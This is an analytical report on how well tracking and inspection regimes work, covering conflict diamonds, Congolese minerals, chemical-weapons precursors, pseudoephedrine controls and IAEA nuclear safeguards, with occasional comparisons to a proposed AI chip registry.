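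A large share of the smuggled diamonds went through Cameroon, which belongs to the Kimberley Process and can issue certificates. A stone that crosses the border unnoticed can therefore leave Cameroon legally as a Cameroonian diamond. One buyer in Cameroon told the campaign group Partnership Africa Canada, for its report *From Conflict to Illicit*, that "traceability of diamonds between Cameroon and the Central African Republic is a joke". According to IPIS, the Kimberley Process stopped only a handful of shipments from the two countries it has placed under embargo, the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire.

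The embargo also hurt people it was supposed to protect. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, which draws on interviews with miners, traders and officials, found that the embargo often harmed small-scale miners more than armed groups. Buyers paid less for the country's diamonds because of the risk to their own reputations. As diamond prices also fell, many miners switched to gold, which had no embargo and became a growing source of money for armed groups.

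The Kimberley Process lifted its embargo on diamonds from the Central African Republic in November 2024 (JCK, *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*). Since then the scheme has classed no diamonds as conflict diamonds. The UN Panel of Experts (2023) had found that armed groups were still causing trouble in the areas the government wanted to reopen, though not systematically. IPIS attributes the decision largely to political pressure and warns that it creates a new way to launder Russian diamonds, since traders could send them to the Central African Republic and export them as local ones. A sudden jump in exports would normally look suspicious, but after an embargo everyone expects one.

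The Kimberley Process claims that it keeps 99.8 per cent of the world's diamond trade free of conflict diamonds. This figure is weak evidence of how well the scheme works. The Central African Republic's estimated 330,000 carats equal about 0.3 per cent of world production in 2025. Even if rebels had profited from all of them and the scheme had stopped none, about 99.7 per cent of the world's diamonds could still have been conflict-free.

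### When the government is the one using violence

The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. The definition leaves out diamonds linked to violence by a government's own forces, which became a problem in Zimbabwe. In 2008 the army seized the Marange diamond fields and killed around 200 miners, according to Global Witness, a campaign group that had helped create the scheme. The Kimberley Process restricted exports from Marange for a time but later authorised two companies to sell diamonds from there.

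In June 2011 campaign groups walked out of a Kimberley Process meeting in Kinshasa over violence, smuggling and illegal military involvement at Marange (Global Witness, 2011). Global Witness left the scheme later that year. It also accused members of failing to stop the trade in conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and of tolerating years of open rule-breaking by Venezuela. In its view, the scheme now helped launder diamonds because dealers could mix dirty stones with clean ones.

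The World Diamond Council, which represents the industry, asked Global Witness to reconsider. It conceded that progress was sometimes slow but said the restrictions on Marange proved that the scheme "does have teeth", according to JCK. It also argued that critics cannot improve the scheme from outside. IMPACT, another founding group, formerly called Partnership Africa Canada, left in 2017 after a year of talks produced none of the reforms it wanted. Its director said that consumers "are being sold something that is not real", according to IMPACT's *Founding civil society member announces it is leaving Kimberley Process* (2017).

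Members came close to widening the definition at their annual meeting in Dubai in November 2025. The proposal covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups. The EU, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine rejected it because it left out state forces, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"* (2025). Every change requires consensus, so any one of them could have blocked it. African producers replied that a reference to state forces would threaten their sovereignty. The meeting's chair said 30 countries, including every African country present, had supported the proposal.

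Many participants thought the EU was really aiming at Russia, whose diamonds carry ordinary conflict-free certificates. In its statement *Kimberley Process* (2025), the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) says that Russia mines about a third of the world's diamonds and uses the proceeds to fund its war in Ukraine. The campaign groups still in the scheme also wanted it to cover state violence, but they refused to blame one side, saying in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, 2025) that vetoes had come from all sides.

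The coalition considered the scheme's controls a bigger problem than its definition. Some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit, and others did not submit annual reports, so nobody had even basic statistics for them. The coalition also expected members to veto any attempt to apply a wider definition, in which case widening it would do little.

The Dubai meeting ended without a joint statement or a chair for 2026. India later took the chair, but the definition was still unchanged when India opened the next annual meeting in New Delhi on 30 November 2026. Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, told delegates they needed "a decision on two words", not another round of reform talks, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. He also asked them to fund a permanent secretariat, since the chair changes every year.

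### Tracing Russian diamonds

Because the Kimberley Process would not act against Russia, the G7 countries imposed their own restrictions. They banned diamonds imported directly from Russia from January 2024, and from March they extended the ban to Russian stones cut in other countries, starting with the larger ones.

The second ban is much harder to enforce. India cuts and polishes more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds, and a Russian stone that has been through a workshop in Surat looks like any other. An importer can prove a stone's origin only with records that begin while it is still rough. The EU planned to register rough diamonds when they entered the G7 market and to follow each one through cutting. It wanted to make such evidence compulsory in September 2024, but postponed the requirement to March 2025 and then to January 2026. African producers had objected that sending their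 stones through Antwerp for checks would add costs and delays.

IPIS nevertheless credits the G7 sanctions with significant advances in tracing. A large diamond is valuable enough to justify its own scan and digital record, which makes it more like a phone than a sack of ore.

### Asking suppliers where the metal came from

For metals, governments have relied more on companies. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010, covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, all of which electronics makers use. Armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo were making money from these minerals. The law requires companies listed in the United States to ask where the metals in their products came from and to publish the answer, but it does not forbid companies to buy these minerals.

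A phone maker rarely knows any mines, so it asks its parts suppliers, who ask their own suppliers, and so on up the chain until someone names a smelter or refinery. If the phone maker has reason to believe that the metal came from Congo or a neighbouring country, it must investigate further and file a report. This kind of inquiry into supply-chain risks is called due diligence.

Smelters and refineries are the choke point in the supply chain, because a few hundred of them process most of the metal that passes from thousands of mines to thousands of manufacturers. Chip factories occupy a similar position. The smelter is also the last place where anyone can connect the metal to a mine, because melting destroys the evidence of its origin. Industry programmes therefore send auditors to smelters to examine purchase records and compare the amount of ore bought with the amount of metal produced.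 A manufacturer can then check whether its smelters are on a list of those that have passed.

The most widely used scheme at the mines is ITSCI, which the tin and tantalum industries set up. A government agent weighs a sack of ore, attaches a numbered tag and records the weight and the mine. The sack gets a second tag after a trader processes the ore. But the tags identify the sack rather than the ore, and a bribed agent can tag ore from somewhere else. In *The ITSCI Laundromat* (2022), Global Witness alleged that this had happened on a large scale, including with ore from militia-controlled mines. ITSCI rejected the allegations.

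The EU's rules have applied since January 2021. They place the duty on firms that import more than a set amount of the ores and metals, but not on firms that import finished products. They cover conflict areas anywhere in the world, which avoids singling out Congo and its neighbours.

IPIS prefers due diligence to Kimberley-style certificates, although it admits that its progress has been uneven and at times disappointing. A government that has certified its diamonds has a reason to hide problems, whereas a company required to look for risks can report one without losing its right to trade. But a company may find it simpler to stop buying from the region.

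### What the inquiries cost and found

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces section 1502, predicted that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion to start complying, then $207 million to $609 million a year. Tulane University and the software firm Assent Compliance later estimated from a survey that the first reports, in 2014, cost about $709 million. About 1,300 companies filed, so the average was roughly half a million dollars each.

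The survey's total is about a fifth of the SEC's prediction. But the SEC also counted costs to suppliers that did not have to file reports, so its prediction was probably less wrong than it looks. Assent sells compliance software, so it has an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to understate the cost.

Most companies at first learned little for this money. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 30 per cent of the companies that filed in 2014 could determine after an initial inquiry whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbours. The share rose to 49 per cent in 2015, as more smelters agreed to audits and suppliers got used to the questions. The companies that reached an answer usually relied on their smelters' records, so they could still be wrong.

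Enforcement then weakened. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that forcing companies to describe their own products as "not found to be DRC conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that skipped the further investigation.

### Effects on violence and welfare in Congo

Many buyers responded to the law by avoiding Congolese minerals altogether. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, compared infant deaths before and after the law in villages near mines for the targeted minerals, using villages elsewhere to account for general trends. By their most conservative estimate, the law raised the probability that an infant would die near these mines by at least 143 per cent. They found some evidence that mothers had cut back on health care, presumably because mining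 incomes had fallen.

*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) used a similar before-and-after comparison to study conflict in Congolese territories with different numbers of mines. In a territory with the average number of gold mines, the law increased battles by 44 per cent and looting by 51 per cent. A likely reason is that armed groups moved to gold when the other minerals became harder to sell. Gold is valuable in small amounts and easy to smuggle, and a refiner can melt it with gold from anywhere.

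In September 2010, weeks after the law passed, Congo's president suspended small-scale mining in the eastern provinces for about six months, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate in both studies. If he did so because of American pressure, the harm is an indirect effect of the law, but if he had other reasons, the studies attribute too much harm to the law. The price of gold was also rising quickly in those years, which would have attracted armed groups to gold mines even without the law.

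Supporters of the law replied that it had driven armed groups out of the mines it could reach. The Enough Project, an American campaign group, reported in 2014 that armed groups had left 67 per cent of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines surveyed. This is compatible with the results of Stoop and colleagues, since groups that left tin mines could have moved to gold mines. A count of peaceful tin mines is therefore poor evidence that the region as a whole became safer.

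In October 2024 GAO found no empirical evidence that the disclosure rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It also found that the rule was associated with a spread of violence around small-scale gold mines.

The tin and tantalum mines did not stay free of armed groups either. In April 2024 the M23, a rebel group that UN experts say Rwanda supports, captured Rubaya, one of the world's largest sources of coltan (tantalum ore). In a report that December, the experts estimated that the group was collecting about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade there. They also found that at least 150 tonnes of coltan had crossed illegally into Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local ore. They called this the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply chains in a decade. Rwanda denies supporting the M23 or profiting from Congolese minerals.

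Rwandan ore can be sold legally with Rwandan tags, so a smelter that bought the mixture could have had complete paperwork for it. Greg Lui's servers allegedly travelled under similar cover, with a neighbouring country as the false destination rather than the false origin. An auditor could have detected the coltan by comparing Rwanda's exports with what its mines can produce, a method closer to how nuclear inspectors measure material. German government geologists have also developed a laboratory test that compares the chemical make-up of ore with samples from known mines. It can expose a false origin, but only if someone has sampled the right mines and tests the ore before it is smelted.

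## Does tracking chemical ingredients prevent forbidden products?

Tracking has made some chemical ingredients harder to divert, but drug producers have usually found another supplier, another country or another ingredient. Trade records for chemical weapons ingredients contain too many discrepancies to show how much is diverted. A chemical has no serial number, and it disappears once someone turns it into something else. Regulators can therefore only record amounts, such as how many tonnes a factory made or how many boxes of cold medicine a customer bought.

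### Three lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, bans chemical weapons and requires members to report on chemicals that could be used as weapons or to make them. It sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. India's authority for the treaty, NACWC, roughly describes the schedules as chemical weapons, their precursors (ingredients) and dual-use chemicals.

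The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty's inspections. Under the criteria in its *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been developed or used as weapons, and their close relatives. These include nerve agents and have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 includes chemicals that could be used in the last stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical. Schedule 3 chemicals are also risky, but industry makes them in bulk. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is on Schedule 3 because manufacturers need it to make plastics.

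Companies report to their own government, which passes national figures on to the OPCW. The British authority contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Members must also declare plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

The trade rules follow the same order of risk. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to each other, for a few purposes such as medical research, and both sides must give notice in advance. They may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Non-members that want Schedule 3 chemicals must certify that they will use them peacefully. A study published by the World Trade Organization credits the Convention's measures with helping to stop the spread of chemical weapons and encouraging countries to join. The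 second effect is plausible because countries outside the treaty lose suppliers.

### Two hundred inspections

Members had declared 5,502 chemical facilities by the end of 2024 (OPCW, 2025), of which 5,072 were large enough for inspectors to visit. The last column of the table shows the number of sites open to inspection divided by the number of inspections that year.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Years between visits at that rate |
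|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

The real intervals are somewhat shorter for a plant in both of the last two rows, because inspectors can visit it under either heading. Still, the manager of an ordinary chemical plant might see the inspectors once in a career.

The 200 inspections took 2,223 inspector-days, or about 11 each. Inspectors took and analysed samples in only six inspections. They recorded no "uncertainties", but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections they recommended that the country add information to its declarations. Three more visits were unnecessary because the country had wrongly declared a plant as large enough to inspect. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and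 it has not returned to that number.

These inspectors visit sites that governments have declared. A member that suspects a secret site can request a "challenge inspection" at short notice, but no member did so in 2024. A false or incomplete declaration can remain unresolved for years. The OPCW began questioning Syria's declaration of its weapons programme in 2014 and still had open questions when the government fell in December 2024. Armed groups file no declarations at all, and OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Islamic State had fired sulfur mustard at the Syrian town of Marea in 2015.

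### When exporter and importer disagree

The OPCW compares exporting and importing countries' figures, as the Kimberley Process does for diamonds. A shipment diverted on its way from Germany to Brazil should appear only in the German figures.

In practice the figures usually don't match. Members' declarations for 2023 contained 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, of which 807 were large enough that members had to declare them. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those, or 70 per cent, involving 89 countries.

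Such gaps could have many innocent causes. If a shipment leaves Hamburg in December and reaches Santos in January, the two countries report it in different years. An exporter may name the country of the trader who bought the goods instead of the country where they end up. Late reports also leave gaps, at least temporarily, and 26 of the 102 members that reported for 2023 missed the deadline.

Countries also differ in what they count. Britain reports Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals in any amount, according to the UK government, so some of its small exports will have no matching entry in the importer's figures. That would mostly affect transfers outside the 807. But an importing country that ignores small purchases could also miss many that add up to a large total.

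The OPCW does not say how many of the 567 discrepancies have an innocent cause. If one of them concealed a diversion, investigators might have to rule out as many as 566 others to find it. European pharmacists have a similar problem with false alerts. Nuclear inspectors also look for gaps between figures, but they measure some of the material themselves.

The records for Schedule 1 chemicals are far better. Countries reported 29 transfers for 2023, and both sides had notified and declared 28 of them. The advance notice and the small number of transfers probably both help. Trade in Schedule 3 chemicals came to about 569,000 tonnes among 124 countries, so matching both sides' records equally well would take much more work.

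Prosecutors have occasionally caught sellers without comparing countries' trade declarations. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals in the 1980s that its government used to make mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not exist when he made the sales, so there were no declarations to compare. Under today's rules, an honest exporting country would have declared the sales but Iraq might not have, creating another discrepancy between exporters' and importers' declarations.

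### How the rules reached the pharmacy counter

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in common cold medicines, is also used to make the illegal stimulant methamphetamine. Only large industrial plants can make pseudoephedrine, so American lawmakers hoped to stop its diversion by supervising a few suppliers.

*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how producers got around one law after another by switching to products Congress had left out. A 1988 law covered the bulk powder but not finished medicines, so producers turned to tablets. Laws in 1993 and 1996 covered more kinds of tablets, but the 1996 law exempted those in blister packs, as did another law in 2000.

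The strongest evidence that controls can work comes from May 1995, when the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that had apparently been providing more than half of the ingredients for methamphetamine. The 1993 law had let the agency revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia 2009) compared methamphetamine's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, drug tests of people under arrest, and crime before and after the shutdown.

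| Measure | Change after the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Price | tripled |
| Purity | fell from 90 to 20 per cent |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | fell by 50 per cent |
| Treatment admissions | fell by 35 per cent |
| Use among people under arrest | fell by 55 per cent |

The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime at any point.

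The study's evidence for the immediate effect is convincing, because few other events could have halved hospital admissions so suddenly. Its evidence on what came next is weaker, because it mainly compares one period with another and cannot easily separate the producers' recovery from other changes in the drug market or national policy. The intervention was also unusually large because two firms supplied half the market, and few later controls removed so much supply at once.

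### Limits, identity checks and logs

Police reported 24,155 methamphetamine "lab incidents" in 2004. The count includes dump sites, chemicals and glassware as well as working laboratories. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the sale of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine or the related drug ephedrine. The states limited how much a customer could buy, and most required identification. Shops had to keep the medicine out of customers' reach, and in 24 states they also had to record each buyer in a logbook. A federal law extended similar rules nationwide in 2006.

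The states acted at different times, so Dobkin and his co-authors could compare those that had restrictions with those that did not yet have them. They estimate that the restrictions cut the number of laboratories in a state by 36 per cent. Most of the laboratories that disappeared were small, so domestic production fell by only about 25 per cent. The price of the drug, adjusted for purity, did not rise, and the share of positive drug tests did not change significantly among employees or hospital patients. They conclude that users probably got the drug from elsewhere, and the DEA reported rising imports from Mexico at the time.

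A pharmacist with a paper logbook cannot see what a customer has already bought at other shops. An electronic log links the shops and can block a sale that would take the customer over the limit. The main American system, the National Precursor Log Exchange, blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states in 2011, or nearly 3 per cent of attempts, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013). Those figures come from the company that runs the system. They are weak evidence of how much diversion it prevented, because the blocked buyers also include people who were too young to buy the medicine, and probably some with a bad cold who came back too early.

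Producers responded by splitting their purchases among many buyers. If the limit is two boxes a month, a producer who wants 40 can recruit 20 people to buy two each, and all 20 will look like ordinary customers in the log. The police call this "smurfing", and the recruits have included students, homeless people and the elderly.

False IDs make the log even easier to evade. In 2012, police in Tennessee uncovered a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months. The log had blocked only one of their purchases. GAO also reports that prosecutors had begun to prefer eyewitnesses to the log because they could no longer be sure the names in it were real.

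Lab incidents rose in the three states that had used electronic logs the longest.

| State | Electronic log since | Lab incidents that year | Lab incidents in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 223 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 903 | 2,326 |
| Kentucky | 2008 | 442 | 1,758 |

Incidents were rising elsewhere too, partly because producers had found a simpler method that suited small laboratories. The national total rose from 6,951 in 2007 to 13,530 in 2011, according to Safety News Alert's *Would prescription-only pseudoephedrine cut down on meth use?*, citing GAO figures. But these three states account for about 62 per cent of that increase. States with a serious problem may have been the first to adopt the log, and incidents might have risen further without it. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that the log kept the medicine away from producers.

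The log was more useful to investigators than to pharmacists. Detectives in Tennessee put a known suspect on a watch list, got an e-mail when the suspect bought the medicine, and found that the suspect had sold it to a producer in Mississippi. In Iowa, officials used the records to estimate how much medicine a suspect had diverted.

Blocking a sale can also deprive the police of a lead. Tennessee and Indiana had earlier used systems that let a customer exceed the limit and then reported the purchase, which gave officers an offence to investigate and grounds for a search warrant. Once the new system began refusing those sales, the same people stayed within the limit and became harder to find. Designers of a chip registry would face the same choice if the registry could either refuse a suspicious transfer or allow it and monitor what happened next.

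The makers of cold medicines pay for the electronic log and provide it to states for free. They have a commercial reason to do so, because a state that trusts the log is less likely to require a prescription for their medicines. GAO warns that the companies may not pay for it indefinitely.

### Prescriptions in Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in July 2006, and Mississippi followed in July 2010. Splitting purchases among 20 recruits is much more work when each of them has to persuade a doctor to write a prescription.

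Lab incidents fell in both states. In Mississippi they dropped by 66 per cent from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. In Oregon most of the fall came too early for the prescription law to explain. Incidents there had already dropped by nearly 63 per cent between 2004 and 2005.

Laboratory incidents also fell in neighbouring states that did not require prescriptions. From 2005 to 2011 they fell by 94 per cent in Washington and 76 per cent in California. From 2009 to 2011 they fell by more than half in every state bordering Mississippi except Tennessee. Some of the later decline may reflect less reporting rather than fewer incidents. The DEA paid for cleaning up laboratories, which gave local police a reason to report them, but the money ran out for most of 2011.

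Missouri offers a closer comparison because some of its towns and counties required prescriptions and others did not. Laboratory incidents rose by nearly 7 per cent across the state between 2010 and 2011 but fell by almost half in the south-east, where most of the places requiring prescriptions were. GAO concludes that prescription laws appear to have contributed to the decline in laboratories. It found no substantial increase in doctors' and pharmacists' work, but lacked the data to measure the burden on patients.

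Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared Mississippi under the law with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without it. They also found fewer small laboratories, and no evidence of an effect on the drug's price. They think the law probably didn't change how much of the drug people used, because production could move to another state.

Mississippi and Oregon both repealed their prescription laws in 2021. The medicine makers' association, CHPA (2021), called the repeal in Mississippi "a major victory for consumer health". In Oregon, the repeal's sponsor, Bill Post, agreed that the prescription law had worked. "Meth labs went way down to almost nothing," he said, according to the Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House* (2021). Since January 2022, adults in Oregon have been able to buy pseudoephedrine by showing photo identification,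 and pharmacists record each sale electronically.

### Production moves abroad

By 2021 drug producers were using the medicine less because alternatives had become cheaper and easier to get, as Our Tupelo, a local news site in Mississippi, reported during the debate there. Much of the production had also left the country. American output fell 56 per cent between 2010 and 2015, according to DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, and Mexico became the main supplier.

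The controls do not seem to have made methamphetamine scarce. Scarcity should have raised its price, but the price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while average purity rose from 56 to 92 per cent. Seizures in Pennsylvania increased by 1,500 per cent between 2008 and 2023, according to *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time*. Nationally, overdose deaths involving methamphetamine rose from 547 in 1999 to 32,537 in 2021. Seizures also depend on how hard the police look, and many of those who died had taken opioids as well, but neither figure suggests a shortage.

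The American controls probably did not cause all of this, since large foreign producers might have undercut the small laboratories anyway. But the controls could not track production that moved to places the pharmacy log did not cover or switched to ingredients it did not list. Buyers who switched to AI chips just below a registry's performance threshold would escape tracking in the same way.

The Czech Republic also had many small methamphetamine producers when it restricted the drug's ingredients. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no overall change in arrests afterwards and no clear benefit to public health, but more involvement by organised crime and foreigners. Small producers had depended on local pharmacies, while larger groups could bring in supplies from abroad.

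Some researchers view ingredient controls more favourably. Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* reviews twelve studies by James K. Cunningham (a different Cunningham) and his team, covering heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine. In these studies, the controls were associated with lower purity, fewer seizures and less demand for treatment and hospital care. This is compatible with the 1995 findings, since a sudden shortage can do some good before suppliers adapt. Researchers disagree mostly about how long the benefits last and whether they justify the controls.

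Having fewer domestic laboratories was a benefit even where drug use did not fall. These laboratories can explode, and they leave toxic waste in homes where children live. Decontaminating an average site has cost an estimated $50,000, which the property owner usually pays. One Indiana police agency put its own cost at more than $2,000 per laboratory.

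## How do nuclear inspectors check that no material is missing?

Nuclear inspectors count, weigh and sample the material at a site and compare the results with the operator's records. This works well for items such as fuel rods, but at a large plant that handles plutonium in liquid form, the measurement error can be bigger than the amount needed for a bomb. Inspectors also cannot account for material at sites that a government has kept secret or closed to them.

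### What governments declare and inspectors check

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to make them. They must also accept "safeguards", checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that the checks focus on uranium and plutonium because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. The checks do not cover the radioactive sources that hospitals and factories sometimes lose.

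A government must declare every site that holds nuclear material, except for mines, ore mills and some waste facilities. Operators keep accounts of what enters and leaves each area. The government sends these accounts to the agency, along with floor plans that inspectors compare with the actual buildings. Even a false declaration can help inspectors if it is detailed, because specific claims are easier to disprove.

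Suppose a storeroom holds 200 cans of plutonium. On their first visit, inspectors count the cans, test them with radiation detectors and send a few samples to a laboratory. Then they install a camera and put a tamper-indicating seal on the door. Each seal has a unique identifier that is hard to copy, which makes the seal hard to replace unnoticed. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the video shows that nobody went in, the earlier measurements are still valid, so inspectors don't have to repeat them. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

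Inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity" of material, which the agency defines as roughly the amount a country would need for one nuclear weapon. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that enrichment concentrates. Critics argue that these amounts are too high.

The agency also has a timeliness goal, which is to notice a loss before a country could make a weapon from the material. Inspectors therefore check stocks every one, three or twelve months, depending on how close the material is to being usable in a weapon. According to Baker, critics consider these intervals outdated because modern plants can enrich uranium much faster than older ones.

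### When the measurement error is bigger than a bomb's worth

The basic calculation in material accountancy is simple:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. The table shows a year at a large hypothetical plant.

| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 |
| Receipts | 8,000 |
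| Shipments, including waste | 7,900 |
| Closing stock | 580 |
| Missing | 20 |

The missing 20 kg is two and a half significant quantities. But nobody can measure the plutonium in a tank of dissolved fuel exactly. A typical error of 1 per cent of the plutonium received would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. So an honest operator could easily report a gap of 20 kg, and a gap of zero would not prove that all the plutonium was there.

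Inspectors have to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of years at a plant where nothing is missing, they have to accept any gap below about 130 kg. The loss of a significant quantity, 8 kg, would then raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 to about 6 per cent.

Calculating the balance more often helps. The plant receives about 670 kg a month, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg, which is below a significant quantity. But the staff would have to measure everything in the tanks and pipes twelve times a year, and those measurements also have errors. A scale that reads slightly low will do so every month, so its errors add up over the year. Accountancy alone is therefore not enough at such a plant, and inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and unattended instruments.

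### Counting items and checking a sample

A typical power reactor is easier to check. Its fuel arrives in bundles of rods called assemblies, each with a serial number, and most reactors are refuelled only every year or two, with inspectors present. If an assembly is missing, the count is off by exactly one. AI chips can be counted the same way. However, an inspector can tell real fuel from a dummy with a radiation detector, while checking that a chip is real would require some kind of electronic test.

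Checking every item can take too long, so inspectors often check a random sample. If they choose n items from a stock of N, each item has a chance of n/N of being in the sample. A particular missing item therefore escapes notice with a probability of 1 − n/N. If d items are missing, the probability that they all escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Inspectors choose the highest chance of missing the loss that they will accept, called β, and solve for n:

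n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

In the earlier example, 100 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of failing to detect the loss, β^(1/d) is 0.05^(1/100), or about 0.9705. Subtracting this from 1 and multiplying by 10,000 gives about 295 checks. The number rises steeply if inspectors want to detect a smaller loss.

| Items missing out of 10,000 | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one |
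|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The number of checks inspectors need depends more on the share of items missing than on the size of the stock. If 1,000 of 100,000 items are missing, inspectors need 299 checks, only four more than if 100 of 10,000 are missing.

The formula assumes that the list of items is complete and that inspectors choose from it at random. It also assumes that the site's staff cannot fill a gap after learning which items the inspectors have picked, and that inspectors always recognise a missing or fake item. If they recognised only half of such items, they would need about 590 checks instead of 295. If inspectors find nothing wrong, the chance that nothing is missing also depends on how likely a loss was before the inspection, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

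The significant quantity determines how many missing items inspectors look for. If each can holds 1 kg of plutonium, a loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, could mean eight empty cans or a larger number with a little missing from each. Inspectors look for empty cans by making quick, rough measurements of many cans. To find small losses, they measure a random sample precisely. According to Baker, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

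### Secret sites in Iraq and a false declaration in North Korea

Before 1991, Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons while the agency was inspecting its declared sites. Part of the secret programme operated in buildings next to those sites. Inspectors discovered the programme only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the Gulf War.

The agency's standard agreements were not designed to find secret sites. The negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report such sites, and thought most countries would struggle to produce nuclear material on their own. They also thought governments would not let inspectors look wherever they liked. Libya, Syria and Iran later built secret facilities while bound by this kind of agreement.

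In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors caught a false declaration almost immediately. Samples from their first inspections, in 1992, showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. But finding the discrepancy did not stop the programme. Years of diplomacy failed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty and later built nuclear weapons.

Governments agreed on an Additional Protocol in 1997, mainly in response to Iraq. A country that adopts it must declare more, including its uranium mines, makers of enrichment equipment and other buildings on nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country, by wiping surfaces with a cloth to pick up particles of nuclear material. They still depend heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look.

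The protocol is voluntary, and 137 countries had it in force alongside a standard agreement in 2024, according to the IAEA. The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them was in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had anything undeclared. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* gives the 2025 figures as 75 and 63. The unfinished assessments show how much harder it is to rule out a secret site than to check a declared one, but they are not accusations.

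Baker knows of no major failure by the agency in a country with the protocol. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because hardly any such country is known to have pursued nuclear weapons. Baker counts only Iran, which denies seeking them. Inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites there while Iran was applying the protocol. The record would also leave out any country that had successfully hidden a programme, though Baker argues that governments often have reasons to reveal their weapons, such as deterring enemies.

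### Iran's uranium since June 2025

In Iran, inspectors had a good record of the material until war interrupted their work in June 2025. Before that, they visited Iranian facilities almost every day. At the time, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typical of weapons. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

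Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its checks when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors (IAEA, 2026). It aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, so the next check was overdue by July.

Inspectors regained some access after an agreement with Iran in September 2025. They visited undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, but not the bombed ones (Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). The United Nations reimposed sanctions on Iran later that month, and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement. A new war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026, after which the agency again stopped its checks, according to the Institute for Science and International Security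 (2026), an American research group. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September 2026, but not to the other main sites.

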